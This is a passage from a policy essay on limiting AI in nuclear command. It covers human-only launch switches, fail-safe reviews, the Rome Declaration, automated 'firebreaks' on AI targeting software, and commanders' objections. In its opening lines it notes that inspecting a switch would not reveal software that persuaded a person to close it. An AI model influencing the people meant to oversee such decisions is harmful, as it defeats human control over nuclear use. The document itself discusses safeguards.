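Countries might be able to check some narrower limits. They could agree that a launch order must pass through a switch that only a person can close and that isn't connected to any network, and show one another a sample of the equipment. Inspecting the switch would not reveal anything about the software that had persuaded the person to close it. Countries could also voluntarily exchange information, such as which tasks they would never give to AI. Horowitz and colleagues, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, recommend measures of this kind because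 they build some trust without requiring proof.

### Reviews, firebreaks and the cost of restraint

A government can also reduce the danger on its own by holding fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear power to carry out reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved as its designers intended and that engineers could test it fully, but neither assumption is safe for AI. The developers of the most advanced models and nuclear officers also mostly know little about each other's work.

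Reviews have a large practical advantage over treaties, because a country can benefit from one even if it keeps the results secret and its rivals do nothing. But a review every five years would examine software that had already changed many times, so officials would need to repeat parts of it whenever a new model entered the system. They would also have to examine the intelligence tools and conventional targeting software outside the command network whose output reaches the same leaders.

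In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting near Rome appealed to governments to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association supports this Rome Declaration and also suggests that the major nuclear powers formally commit themselves to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It suggests that they move away from plans for immediate retaliation and declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. It also suggests that their engineers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop an AI system from taking actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

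A firebreak might prevent targeting software from selecting a missile-warning radar until a senior officer had approved it. That rule is sensible for known sites, but it works less well for a mobile launcher that may carry nuclear or conventional warheads, or for a satellite whose nuclear role is unknown to the software's designers. Giving the software a complete list would also mean storing a map of the enemy's nuclear system on computers used by conventional forces. And any device that can block an action might fail to let an order through when leaders need it to, or give an enemy something to attack.

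Commanders have reasons to resist broad limits on AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of American nuclear forces as saying in 2024 that advanced AI would "improve our deterrence posture". His successor said in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's work, where it helps interpret large amounts of data. A rule barring AI from everything that informs a nuclear decision would take those tools away. It might also deprive a president of the extra minutes that Horowitz hopes AI could provide during an alarm.

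This objection is strong against a general ban but weak against most of the proposals above. A country with submarines at sea would lose almost nothing by keeping AI from ordering a launch, since it has no need to retaliate within minutes. Fail-safe reviews would cost some money and cause some delay. Requiring leaders to also see evidence from outside the AI system would take time in a crisis, but less than officers took to end the false alert of June 1980. Giving up launch on warning would be a sacrifice for a country that keeps many of its warheads in silos, as Russia does, and is the proposal such a country is least likely to accept.
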